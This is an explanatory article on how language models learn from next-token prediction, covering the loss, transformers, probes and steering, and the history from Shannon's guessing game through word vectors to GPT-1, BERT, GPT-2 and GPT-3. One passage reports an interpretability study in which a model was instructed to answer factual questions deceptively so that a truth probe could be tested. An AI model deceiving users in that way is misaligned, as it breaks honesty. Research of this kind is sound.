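# Pretraining by next-token prediction, and what it teaches language models about tasks, the world and human values

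## How a language model is trained to predict the next token

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To set these numbers, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, score it on how much probability it gave to each piece of text that actually followed, and adjust the parameters to improve the score. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it is the starting point for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

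Pretrained models can translate, calculate and write code, and they contain a good deal of information about what people believe and value. The training procedure specifies none of these tasks, and nobody labels which statements in the text are true or which opinions are decent. Researchers disagree about why models acquire these abilities and this information, and about how far the information on values helps with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. Many of these disagreements depend on what the training objective rewards, so the objective needs an exact definition.

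### Text that supplies its own answers

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Embeddings start out random, and as training adjusts them, tokens with related meanings move closer together. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "raccoon" ends up nearer to "rabbit" than to "table".

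For each position in a text, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 1. After "Mary had a little", a trained model should put most of the probability on "lamb" and spread the rest over "bit", "money" and thousands of less likely tokens.

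The text itself supplies the correct answers for next-token prediction. If each word in "The sky is blue" is one token, the input is "The", "sky", "is", and the targets are the same sequence shifted by one place, "sky", "is", "blue". Any chunk of text yields one fewer exercise than it has tokens. Researchers call the method self-supervised because no human has to label the data. Earlier machine learning usually used a separate dataset for each task, such as X-ray images that someone had sorted into those with and without tumours.

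Because the training text needs no labels, developers can use more of it than any team of annotators could cover. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a set of slides for Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, says training sets commonly contain 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. One trillion tokens take up roughly 3 to 5 terabytes, and laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they finally use. People still decide which sites to collect, which duplicates to drop and how to balance languages, and these decisions affect what a model can learn.

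### The loss

The score that training tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, with q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) standing for the probability that the model gave to token i after seeing all the earlier ones, it is

L = −(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

averaged over the texts in the training set. Each token costs the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.605. A probability of zero for a token that then turned up would cost infinitely much, so a model does well to leave a little probability on everything.

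Suppose the text is "Mary had a little", and a model predicts each token after "Mary" from the ones before it. It gives "had" a probability of 0.5, "a" a probability of 0.1, and "little" a probability of 0.8.

| Observed token | Probability given | Cost (−ln q) |
|---|---|---|
| had | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| a | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| little | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Average | | 1.073 |

The loss is 1.073 nats per token, and one poor prediction accounts for over two thirds of the total. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, the same loss is 1.55 bits per token. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, here 2.92. A model that spread its probability evenly over 2.92 options at every step would have the same loss.

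No model can bring the loss on real text down to zero, because people do not always continue the same words in the same way. If writers follow a certain phrase with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, a model that gives those words probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611 nats. A model that gives 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.693, and an overconfident model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.765. The lowest of these, 0.611, is the entropy of the text at that point, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. Any loss above the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones.

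The same split holds for whole documents. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write it as

n · L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where p is the true distribution of documents, H(p) its entropy and D(p‖q) the divergence between text and model. Training can do nothing about H(p), whose size for English Claude Shannon tried to estimate as early as 1951. It can only shrink D(p‖q), which is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Since nobody knows p, nobody can read off from a measured loss how much of it is floor and how much is still room for improvement.

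The identity also implies that the ideal model under this objective would reproduce the distribution of human writing, including its misspellings and popular errors. Sebastian Raschka lists truthfulness among the things the loss does not directly reward, since training text contains fiction, outdated material and contradictory claims, and the loss is computed the same way for all of them.

### From the next token to the whole document

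Predicting one token at a time sounds short-sighted, but the objective itself is not. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

q(x₁…xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

In the nursery-rhyme example the product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, and −ln 0.04 is 3.219, the sum of the three losses in the table. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is n times the average loss. Lowering the average next-token loss is therefore the same as raising the probability that the model gives to entire documents. If a definition on page two determines a word on page nine, a model that doesn't use the definition has a higher loss on that word. The same is true when a verb ending has to agree with a distant noun, or when code reuses a variable name chosen forty lines earlier.

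The equivalence between tokens and documents concerns probabilities and leaves out the computation needed to produce them. Cao and Vempala give the example of documents that begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such a document by picking some primes, multiplying them, and putting the product first. A model that works from left to right is given the product first and has to find the factors, a task that most computer scientists believe is intractable for products of two large random primes. Past some size of number, the model fails. What a real network learns therefore also depends on what it can compute in the steps available to it.

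### What training changes, and what a transformer does with context

The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. For each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this process, called gradient descent, a great many times.

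If the model gave "a" a probability of 0.1 and "a" was the token that followed, the gradient pushes the output score of "a" up with a strength of 0.9 (1 minus 0.1). It pushes the scores of all other tokens down with a combined strength of 0.9, divided in proportion to the probability each had. The objective has no separate penalty for wrong tokens. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) states formally that they lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. The model uses the same parameters in many other contexts, so an update from one sentence changes its predictions in related ones. This is how a model can sensibly continue a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. The model can also memorize passages, especially those repeated often in the data.

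Most language models today are transformers, a network design from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the design as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds to. Every token position has its own vector, a list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer of the network makes two additions to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vectors h after layer ℓ are

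h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms.

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value vector. The network compares the current position's query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values using those weights. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", attention can bring information about the trophy to the position of "it". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately, and seems to do much of the retrieval of stored facts. After the last layer, the vector at each position yields the scores for the next token.

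During training, a mask stops each position from using later ones, so the network can score all the predictions in a chunk in one pass without access to the answers. Generating new text is slower because each new token requires another pass. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the calculation runs again on the longer text.

### Base models and post-trained models

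A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", it will probably produce "Paris", because many documents follow that pattern. It may then add a second question, because such documents often contain several.

Slides from a 2026 course at the University of Washington compare a base model's and a post-trained model's responses to the question "What is 2+2?". The base model answered "Four", added that "when you differentiate it, it becomes 0", and then explained in Chinese why nothing with mass can reach the speed of light. The post-trained model answered that 2 + 2 equals 4 and stopped. The prompts differed slightly, because the base model's had the labels "Q:" and "A:" around the question. Both models had the fact, but they differed in what they treated as a fitting continuation.

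Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says this was needed because GPT-3, the company's large 2020 model, had learned to predict internet text rather than to do what a user wants. The line between pretraining and post-training has since blurred, because many developers now add a "mid-training" stage between them to make base models more flexible. Anyone who wants to know what pretraining alone taught a model should still test the base model, but much of the published evidence comes from assistants.

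### Reading and changing the vectors inside

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the vectors the network computes at each layer while it processes a text. The most common tool is the linear probe. To test whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, a researcher runs labelled statements through the model, saves the vector h from one layer for each statement, and fits a simple formula, ŷ = W·h + b, where ŷ is the predicted label. If the formula works on new statements, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers can check the result by fitting a second probe to randomly assigned labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's success is better evidence of the probe's ability to fit labels than of what the model's activations represent.

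A probe can read information that the model does not use. The vector may contain information that no later layer uses, or the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in one case. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a post-trained Google model that they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and split the activations into thousands of simpler components. They ranked the components by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 components. Removing components that ranked high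 on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, which was still more than the 1% flipped by removing random ones. When the researchers ranked the components on one half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12% for components high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe. The study is a preprint and covers one probe in one model.

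Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction, by changing the activations and observing the output. A common method takes the average activation over texts that show some property, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and adds the resulting vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h while the model runs: h̃ = h + αv. If the model's answers change as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on them. How it influences them remains open, because the added vector may disturb several things at once. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering can vary a great deal with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer, so a vector that works on one kind of text may do little on another.

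## From guessing letters to learning reusable features, 1948–2017

Researchers first used prediction to measure language. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined entropy, a measure of unpredictability that determines the lowest loss a language model can achieve. To estimate the entropy of English, he needed to know how well the earlier letters of a text predict the next one.

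### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon first used letter counts to estimate how much information each character carries. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers the figure to 4.03 bits, knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer sequences, and three letters are too few to reflect grammar or subject matter.

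People know these longer patterns without counting them, so in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) Shannon had people guess a passage they had never read, one letter at a time. After a wrong guess he revealed the letter, and the guesser moved on to the next. In a passage that began "The room was not very light", the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right. Most mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible. In a second version the guesser kept trying until the answer was correct. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

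Shannon then replaced each character with the number of guesses it had taken. Suppose the guesser had an identical twin who always guessed in the same order. Given only the list of numbers, the twin could reconstruct the passage, so the list contains as much information as the text. This makes it possible to put limits on the entropy H. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, then

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

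Suppose a guesser needs one guess for 80% of characters and two for the other 20%. Those counts would result if every character were an 80–20 choice between two letters, which gives 0.72 bits per character, the upper bound. They would also result if 60% of the characters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses between two letters, which gives 0.4 bits, the lower bound. The lower bound assumes that the guesser always guesses letters in order of their true probability, which people do only roughly.

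Guesses improved with context. In samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 51% of the time when the guesser knew the four preceding letters and 80% of the time with a hundred. At a hundred letters, the bounds on entropy are 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, and said that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower it further.

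Language models can now play the same game with far more context. Researchers can use a model's loss instead of counting guesses, because the average loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages and compared their losses per character. At 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had taken his results to mean that the entropy levels off at about that point, but the models' loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, so text several pages back still helps to predict the next letter.

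Scheibner and colleagues measured the curve for poetry with one of the models, and it did seem to level off. They could not tell whether this reflects poetry itself or how much of it the model had seen in training. They also followed one model through training and found that its short-range loss came close to its final value early on, while its use of distant context improved much more slowly.

Larger models reach lower figures. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, on excerpts from a mixed collection of text called the Pile. A byte of plain English is usually one character, so both figures are below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. They don't refute his bound, because the text is different and the models can use much more than a hundred characters of context. They are also upper bounds,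 so the true entropy could be lower.

### Learning categories by predicting

Shannon's guessers already knew English, but Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, studied what a network could learn about a sequence by predicting it. The network in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) reads one item at a time. At each step it stores a copy of the values of its hidden units, which sit between input and output, and combines this copy with the next item, so that it has a memory of what came before.

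Elman chose prediction because it requires memory. A network can reproduce its current input without knowing the order of items, but it has to use that order to predict the next one. In one test, he arranged the consonants b, d and g at random and put fixed vowels after each, to make "ba", "dii" and "guuu". The trained network predicted the vowels well and the consonants badly, because the order of the consonants was random. When Elman broke the error down by the features of each sound, he found that the network could predict when a consonant was coming, but not which one.

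He then trained a network on short sentences made from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had an arbitrary code that carried no information about its meaning or grammar. After training, Elman averaged the hidden-unit values for each word and grouped the words whose averages were similar. Nouns separated from verbs, and among the nouns, living things separated from objects. Words of the same class tend to be followed by similar words, so a network that treats them alike makes better predictions. But Elman had generated the sentences from templates that already sorted the words into such classes. The experiment showed that prediction could recover structure from an artificial language, and left open whether it could do so from ordinary text.

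The network's memory could also cover more than the last item or two. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) took the design Elman had first described that year and trained it on strings from a small artificial grammar. The hidden units came to carry information about the whole preceding path through the grammar, to the extent that it helped predict the next symbol.

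### Why word vectors beat counts

Practical language models of the 1990s still relied mostly on counts. A trigram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous two words in the training text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and most of the sensible ones never occur even in a large corpus. For an unseen sequence, the model falls back on shorter ones and loses context. It also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so it learns nothing about dogs from a thousand sentences about cats.

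In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal published a neural language model that dealt with both problems. It gives each word a vector, much like the token embeddings of today's models, joins the vectors of the previous few words, and passes them through a hidden layer to produce a probability for every possible next word. In their example, a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room". "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar surroundings, so they get similar vectors. Because the network's predictions change smoothly with the vectors, similar vectors lead to similar predictions, even for phrases that never appeared in the training text.

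The model was slow to train, largely because it had to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which removed the hidden layer and avoided most of that computation. One version predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, and the other predicts the neighbours from the word. Neither version is much use for generating text, and users generally kept only the word vectors. Training was fast enough to use billions of words, and anyone could download the vectors for use in another program. Differences between vectors often matched relations between words. For instance, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen".

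Word2vec gives each word only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The vectors also contain associations that nobody set out to collect. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) repeats a well-known 2016 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that word vectors related "man" to "computer programmer" in the same way that they related "woman" to "homemaker".

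### A psychological test for word vectors

A single analogy could be a fluke or the result of selective searching. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan therefore adapted an established psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). The original test measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairs are swapped, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association.

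Word vectors have no reaction times, so the researchers used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. For a target word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, the score is

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

If "rose" had an average cosine of 0.4 with the pleasant words and 0.2 with the unpleasant ones, its score would be 0.2. The effect size is the average score of the flowers minus the average score of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. To see whether chance could explain a result, the researchers calculated how often a random division of the words would produce a difference at least as large.

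Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the original psychological studies where possible, and used GloVe vectors, which other researchers had built from 840 billion tokens of web text. With 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words, the effect size was 1.50, where the maximum is 2. The original study, with 32 people, had found 1.35. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one reflects variation among words and the other variation among people. But the effects were in the same direction, as they were in every other test they tried. For example, names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans.

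The vectors also contained ordinary facts. Across 50 occupations in the United States, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. A vector does not indicate whether an association is a fact about employment or a prejudice.

This was early evidence that the statistics of text reflect people's attitudes, and later researchers looked for moral content in vectors for whole sentences. GloVe learns from counts of which words occur near each other, not from next-token prediction, so the result reflects the text more than any training objective. The test is a limited measure of attitudes because it compares groups. A large effect could mean that people like flowers and are indifferent to insects, or that they are indifferent to flowers and dislike insects. The test also averages over everyone who wrote the text,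 and a vector cannot separate writers who hold a stereotype from those who only describe it.

### Pretraining before a labelled task

Word vectors give a program a starting point for individual words, but the part that combines words into sentences still starts from random numbers. *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015) pretrained that part as well, using an LSTM, a recurrent network like Elman's with added controls over what it keeps in memory. Dai and Le first trained the LSTM on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to read a whole document and then reproduce it. They then used the resulting parameters as the starting point for training on a labelled task.

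One task was to classify film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. The researchers trained on 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and tested on 25,000 more.

| Starting point for the LSTM | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 13.50% |
| Word2vec vectors | 10.00% |
| Next-word prediction | 7.64% |
| Reproducing the document | 7.24% |

The paper's text gives an error of 8.98% for next-word prediction instead of 7.64%, but either is lower than the error with word vectors alone. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction came second because it is a short-term objective that teaches a network only about the next few words. But the objective rewards the use of distant context, so a better explanation may be that networks of the time were poor at using that context. Next-word prediction came out ahead on another task, sorting newsgroup emails by topic, with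 an error of 15.3% compared with 15.6% for reproducing the document.

Pretraining the document-reproducing network on more unlabelled text helped. With 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, its error on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes fell from 20.3% to 16.7%. A network that started with only word2vec vectors from Amazon reviews had an error of 23.3%, so most of the benefit must have come from what the rest of the network had learned. An earlier system trained with labels for 215,154 phrases had a lower error, 14.6%, but people had to do a great deal of work to label the phrases.

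The approach soon spread to tasks where the output is also text. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) describes training one language model on input texts and another on output texts, then using them to initialize the two halves of a network that turns input text into output text.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI studied what a large network learns from prediction alone. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network read one byte at a time, so it had to learn even the spelling of words. After a month of training on four graphics processors, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte.

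The researchers then froze the network, ran labelled sentences through it, and trained a simple classifier on the values of its units, much like today's linear probes. On sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, against 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat all earlier results.

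The classifier relied on one unit in particular, whose value rose and fell with the tone of a review as the network read it. A single cut-off on this unit separated positive from negative IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%.

The researchers tested whether the unit also affected the network's output by fixing its value by hand while the network generated text, an early form of steering. With the unit at 1, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1, it wrote complaints about blank packages and broken products. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, which the researchers thought might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

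Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network kept sentiment in a single unit, but they offered a plausible reason why it learned sentiment at all. Whether a reviewer is pleased affects many of the words that follow, so tracking it lowers the loss. On this account, a network should learn whatever helps it predict its particular training text, which is consistent with the weaker results. The network did badly at judging how similar two image captions were, since product reviews rarely resemble captions. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on counts of words and phrases. They recommended training on a wider mix of text.

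Even the sentiment unit needed labelled reviews to set its cut-off. In 2017, researchers usually assumed that prediction supplied useful features but that each task still required its own labelled training, and OpenAI's first GPT model used the same approach a year later. Radford and colleagues expected complex task-specific models to outperform a simple classifier on fixed features when there were enough labels. Neither they nor Dai and Le tested whether a language model could do a task by continuing a suitably worded text.

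## GPT models do tasks they were not trained for, 2018–2020

In 2018, a language model needed training on labelled examples before it could do a task. By 2020, a user could describe a task in a sentence or show a few examples of it, and a large enough model would attempt it with no further training. Most of this change came with OpenAI's first three GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models. The models of 2026 score far higher than these did on the same kinds of task.

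### GPT-1 and fine-tuning

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) pretrained a model on unlabelled text and then trained it on labelled examples, as Dai and Le had done, but used a transformer instead of an LSTM. The model, GPT-1, had 12 layers and 117 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance. The researchers chose books for their long unbroken passages, from which a network can learn to use distant context.

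Researchers call the second stage fine-tuning. When GPT-1 reads an input, its last layer produces a vector h at the final token. Fine-tuning adds a new matrix W, which turns this vector into a probability for each possible label y:

P(y | x₁…xₘ) = softmax(h·W)

The vector h has 768 entries, so W contains only 2,304 numbers for a task with three labels. Training on the labelled examples adjusts W and all the pretrained parameters. Three passes through the examples were usually enough.

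Many tasks involve more than one text, and earlier systems often had a network designed for each task. Radford and colleagues instead rewrote every input as a single sequence. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separator token. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the document, the question and one answer, did the same for every other answer, and compared the results.

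GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. On multiple-choice questions from school English exams, it got 59.0% right, against 53.3% for a combination of nine models. On a dataset of 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0%, against 61.7% for an earlier system. When the researchers trained the same network on the labelled examples without pretraining, its average score over eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

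### Scores that rose before any fine-tuning

In a shorter and less noticed part of the work, Radford and colleagues studied GPT-1 before fine-tuning. They suspected that the network was learning to do some of the tasks during pretraining, because doing them helps to predict text, so they looked for ways to get answers from its next-token probabilities alone.

To classify film reviews, the researchers added "very" to the end of a sentence and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. For exam questions, they picked the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability, given the document and the question. To judge whether a sentence was grammatical, they checked whether its average log probability was above a cut-off. To work out what a pronoun refers to, as in the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, they replaced the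 pronoun with each candidate and chose the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) tested GPT on several tasks at intervals during pretraining, before any fine-tuning, and the scores rose steadily. The model had seen no labelled examples, so the improvement must have come from predicting the text of books. This is what we would expect if learning the tasks helps with prediction, although two things can improve together without one causing the other. The researchers also had to devise a separate method for each task. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. This method works only because someone already knows that the answer should be one of those two words.

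### BERT fills in the blanks

A few months later, Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) did better with a different objective, which let the network use the words on both sides of each position. In "The bank raised its interest rates", the words after "bank" show which kind of bank it is, but a next-token model processing "bank" has only "The" as context.

BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens from the surrounding text. Training hides about 15% of the tokens, mostly behind a placeholder, because a network that sees the whole sentence could simply copy the next token instead of predicting it. Developers then fine-tune BERT much as they would GPT-1, with one added output layer.

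BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests on which GPT-1 had scored 72.8. It also set records on ten other tasks. BERT was the better choice for developers who had labelled data and wanted to classify texts or find answers in them.

### The argument behind GPT-2

OpenAI stayed with next-token prediction. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that it might make training on labelled data unnecessary.

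A translation system estimates p(output | input), the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A general system may have to either translate or summarize the same text, so it must estimate p(output | input, task). In 2018, McCann and colleagues showed that the task can be specified as text. They trained one network on labelled examples written as sequences, such as "translate to French", then an English text, then its French translation.

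Suppose a language model trains on sequences like these and nobody marks which part is the answer. By the chain rule, its loss on a sequence has three parts:

−log q(task, input, output) = −log q(task) − log q(input | task) − log q(output | input, task)

A translation example can be written as a sequence containing an instruction, the source text and its translation. Next-token training measures the prediction loss on all three parts, while supervised training measures it only on the translation. The true probabilities minimize the expected loss on each part, so a model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible also translates as well as the examples allow, even though its objective is not specific to translation.

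That conclusion applies to an ideal model. A real network has limited capacity, and the loss weights all tokens equally, including those of the translation. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large language models could learn several tasks from sequences of this kind, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

Ordinary web pages are also much messier than McCann's sequences. Radford and colleagues thought the argument might still apply, because people who write online often do a task and say what they are doing. They found many examples in their training data. One page quotes a politician's "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose" and then translates it as "Lie lie and something will always remain". Another quotes someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A third gives "As-tu aller au cinéma?" as the French for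 "Did you go to the movies?". That French is ungrammatical, so a model trained on such pages is also trained on their mistakes.

A model that can translate is better at predicting the words that follow a phrase like "which translates as". The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognize and do such tasks because this would improve its predictions. They had no proof of this for real web text, so they built a model to test it.

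### What GPT-2 could do

If the argument was right, the training text should contain as many kinds of task as possible. Radford and colleagues collected web pages from links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. After cleaning, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models on this text. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters.

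GPT-2 did best on tests close to next-token prediction. It beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was a dataset with shuffled sentences, where earlier sentences gave no useful context. On Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, it got 70.7% right, 7 percentage points above the previous best, though the test had only 273 puzzles.

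GPT-2 was also fairly good at answering questions about a document when its prompt contained the document, the conversation so far and the label "A:". It scored 55 on a scale where people score about 89, and matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions. But some of its answers came from shortcuts, such as replying to a "who" question with any name in the document.

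The researchers got summaries by putting "TL;DR:" after a news article and letting the model continue. People online often write these letters, short for "too long; didn't read", before a short version of a long post. The table gives average ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Summary | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Best system trained for the task | 32.75 |
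| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

GPT-2's summaries were poor, hardly better than random sentences from the article. They sometimes got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. The 6.4 points gained by adding "TL;DR:" to the prompt are more interesting, because the researchers changed nothing else. GPT-2 had learned that a summary usually follows those letters.

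GPT-2's translations from English into French were close to useless. They scored 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Replacing each word using a dictionary scored slightly higher. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, while the best system trained without example translations scored 33.5. Even so, the researchers were surprised it did this well, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data. They found only 10 megabytes of French in it, about 500 times less than similar projects normally used.

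GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Alec Radford tried 100 of them himself and got 14 right. The smallest of the four models got less than 1%, so size seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-2's answers were more often right when it gave them a high probability, and it was right on 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Radford and colleagues concluded that zero-shot performance was still far from good enough for practical use.

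### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which was mostly a larger version of GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. The researchers sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

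"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) describes tests of GPT-3 in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only a description of the task. In the one-shot setting it also contains one worked example, and in the few-shot setting it contains as many as fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100. The model's parameters do not change in any setting, so the examples affect its output only as part of the text it continues. GPT-2's results on translation and factual questions were few-shot by this definition, because those prompts also contained examples.

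| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Adding four-digit numbers (% correct) | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers (% correct) | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

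A single example raised GPT-3's score for translating French to English by 12.5 points. One sentence pair is too little to learn French from, so the example must have mostly shown the model what to do and in what form. GPT-3 had learned French in pretraining, where 7% of the words were in languages other than English. Its few-shot score was above 35.0, the best score Brown and colleagues could find for a system trained on translated pairs, though they doubted that this was the best available. GPT-3 was weaker at translating out of English. Its score for English to Romanian was 14 points below those of earlier systems that had learned without translated pairs, perhaps because its tokenizer had been designed for English.

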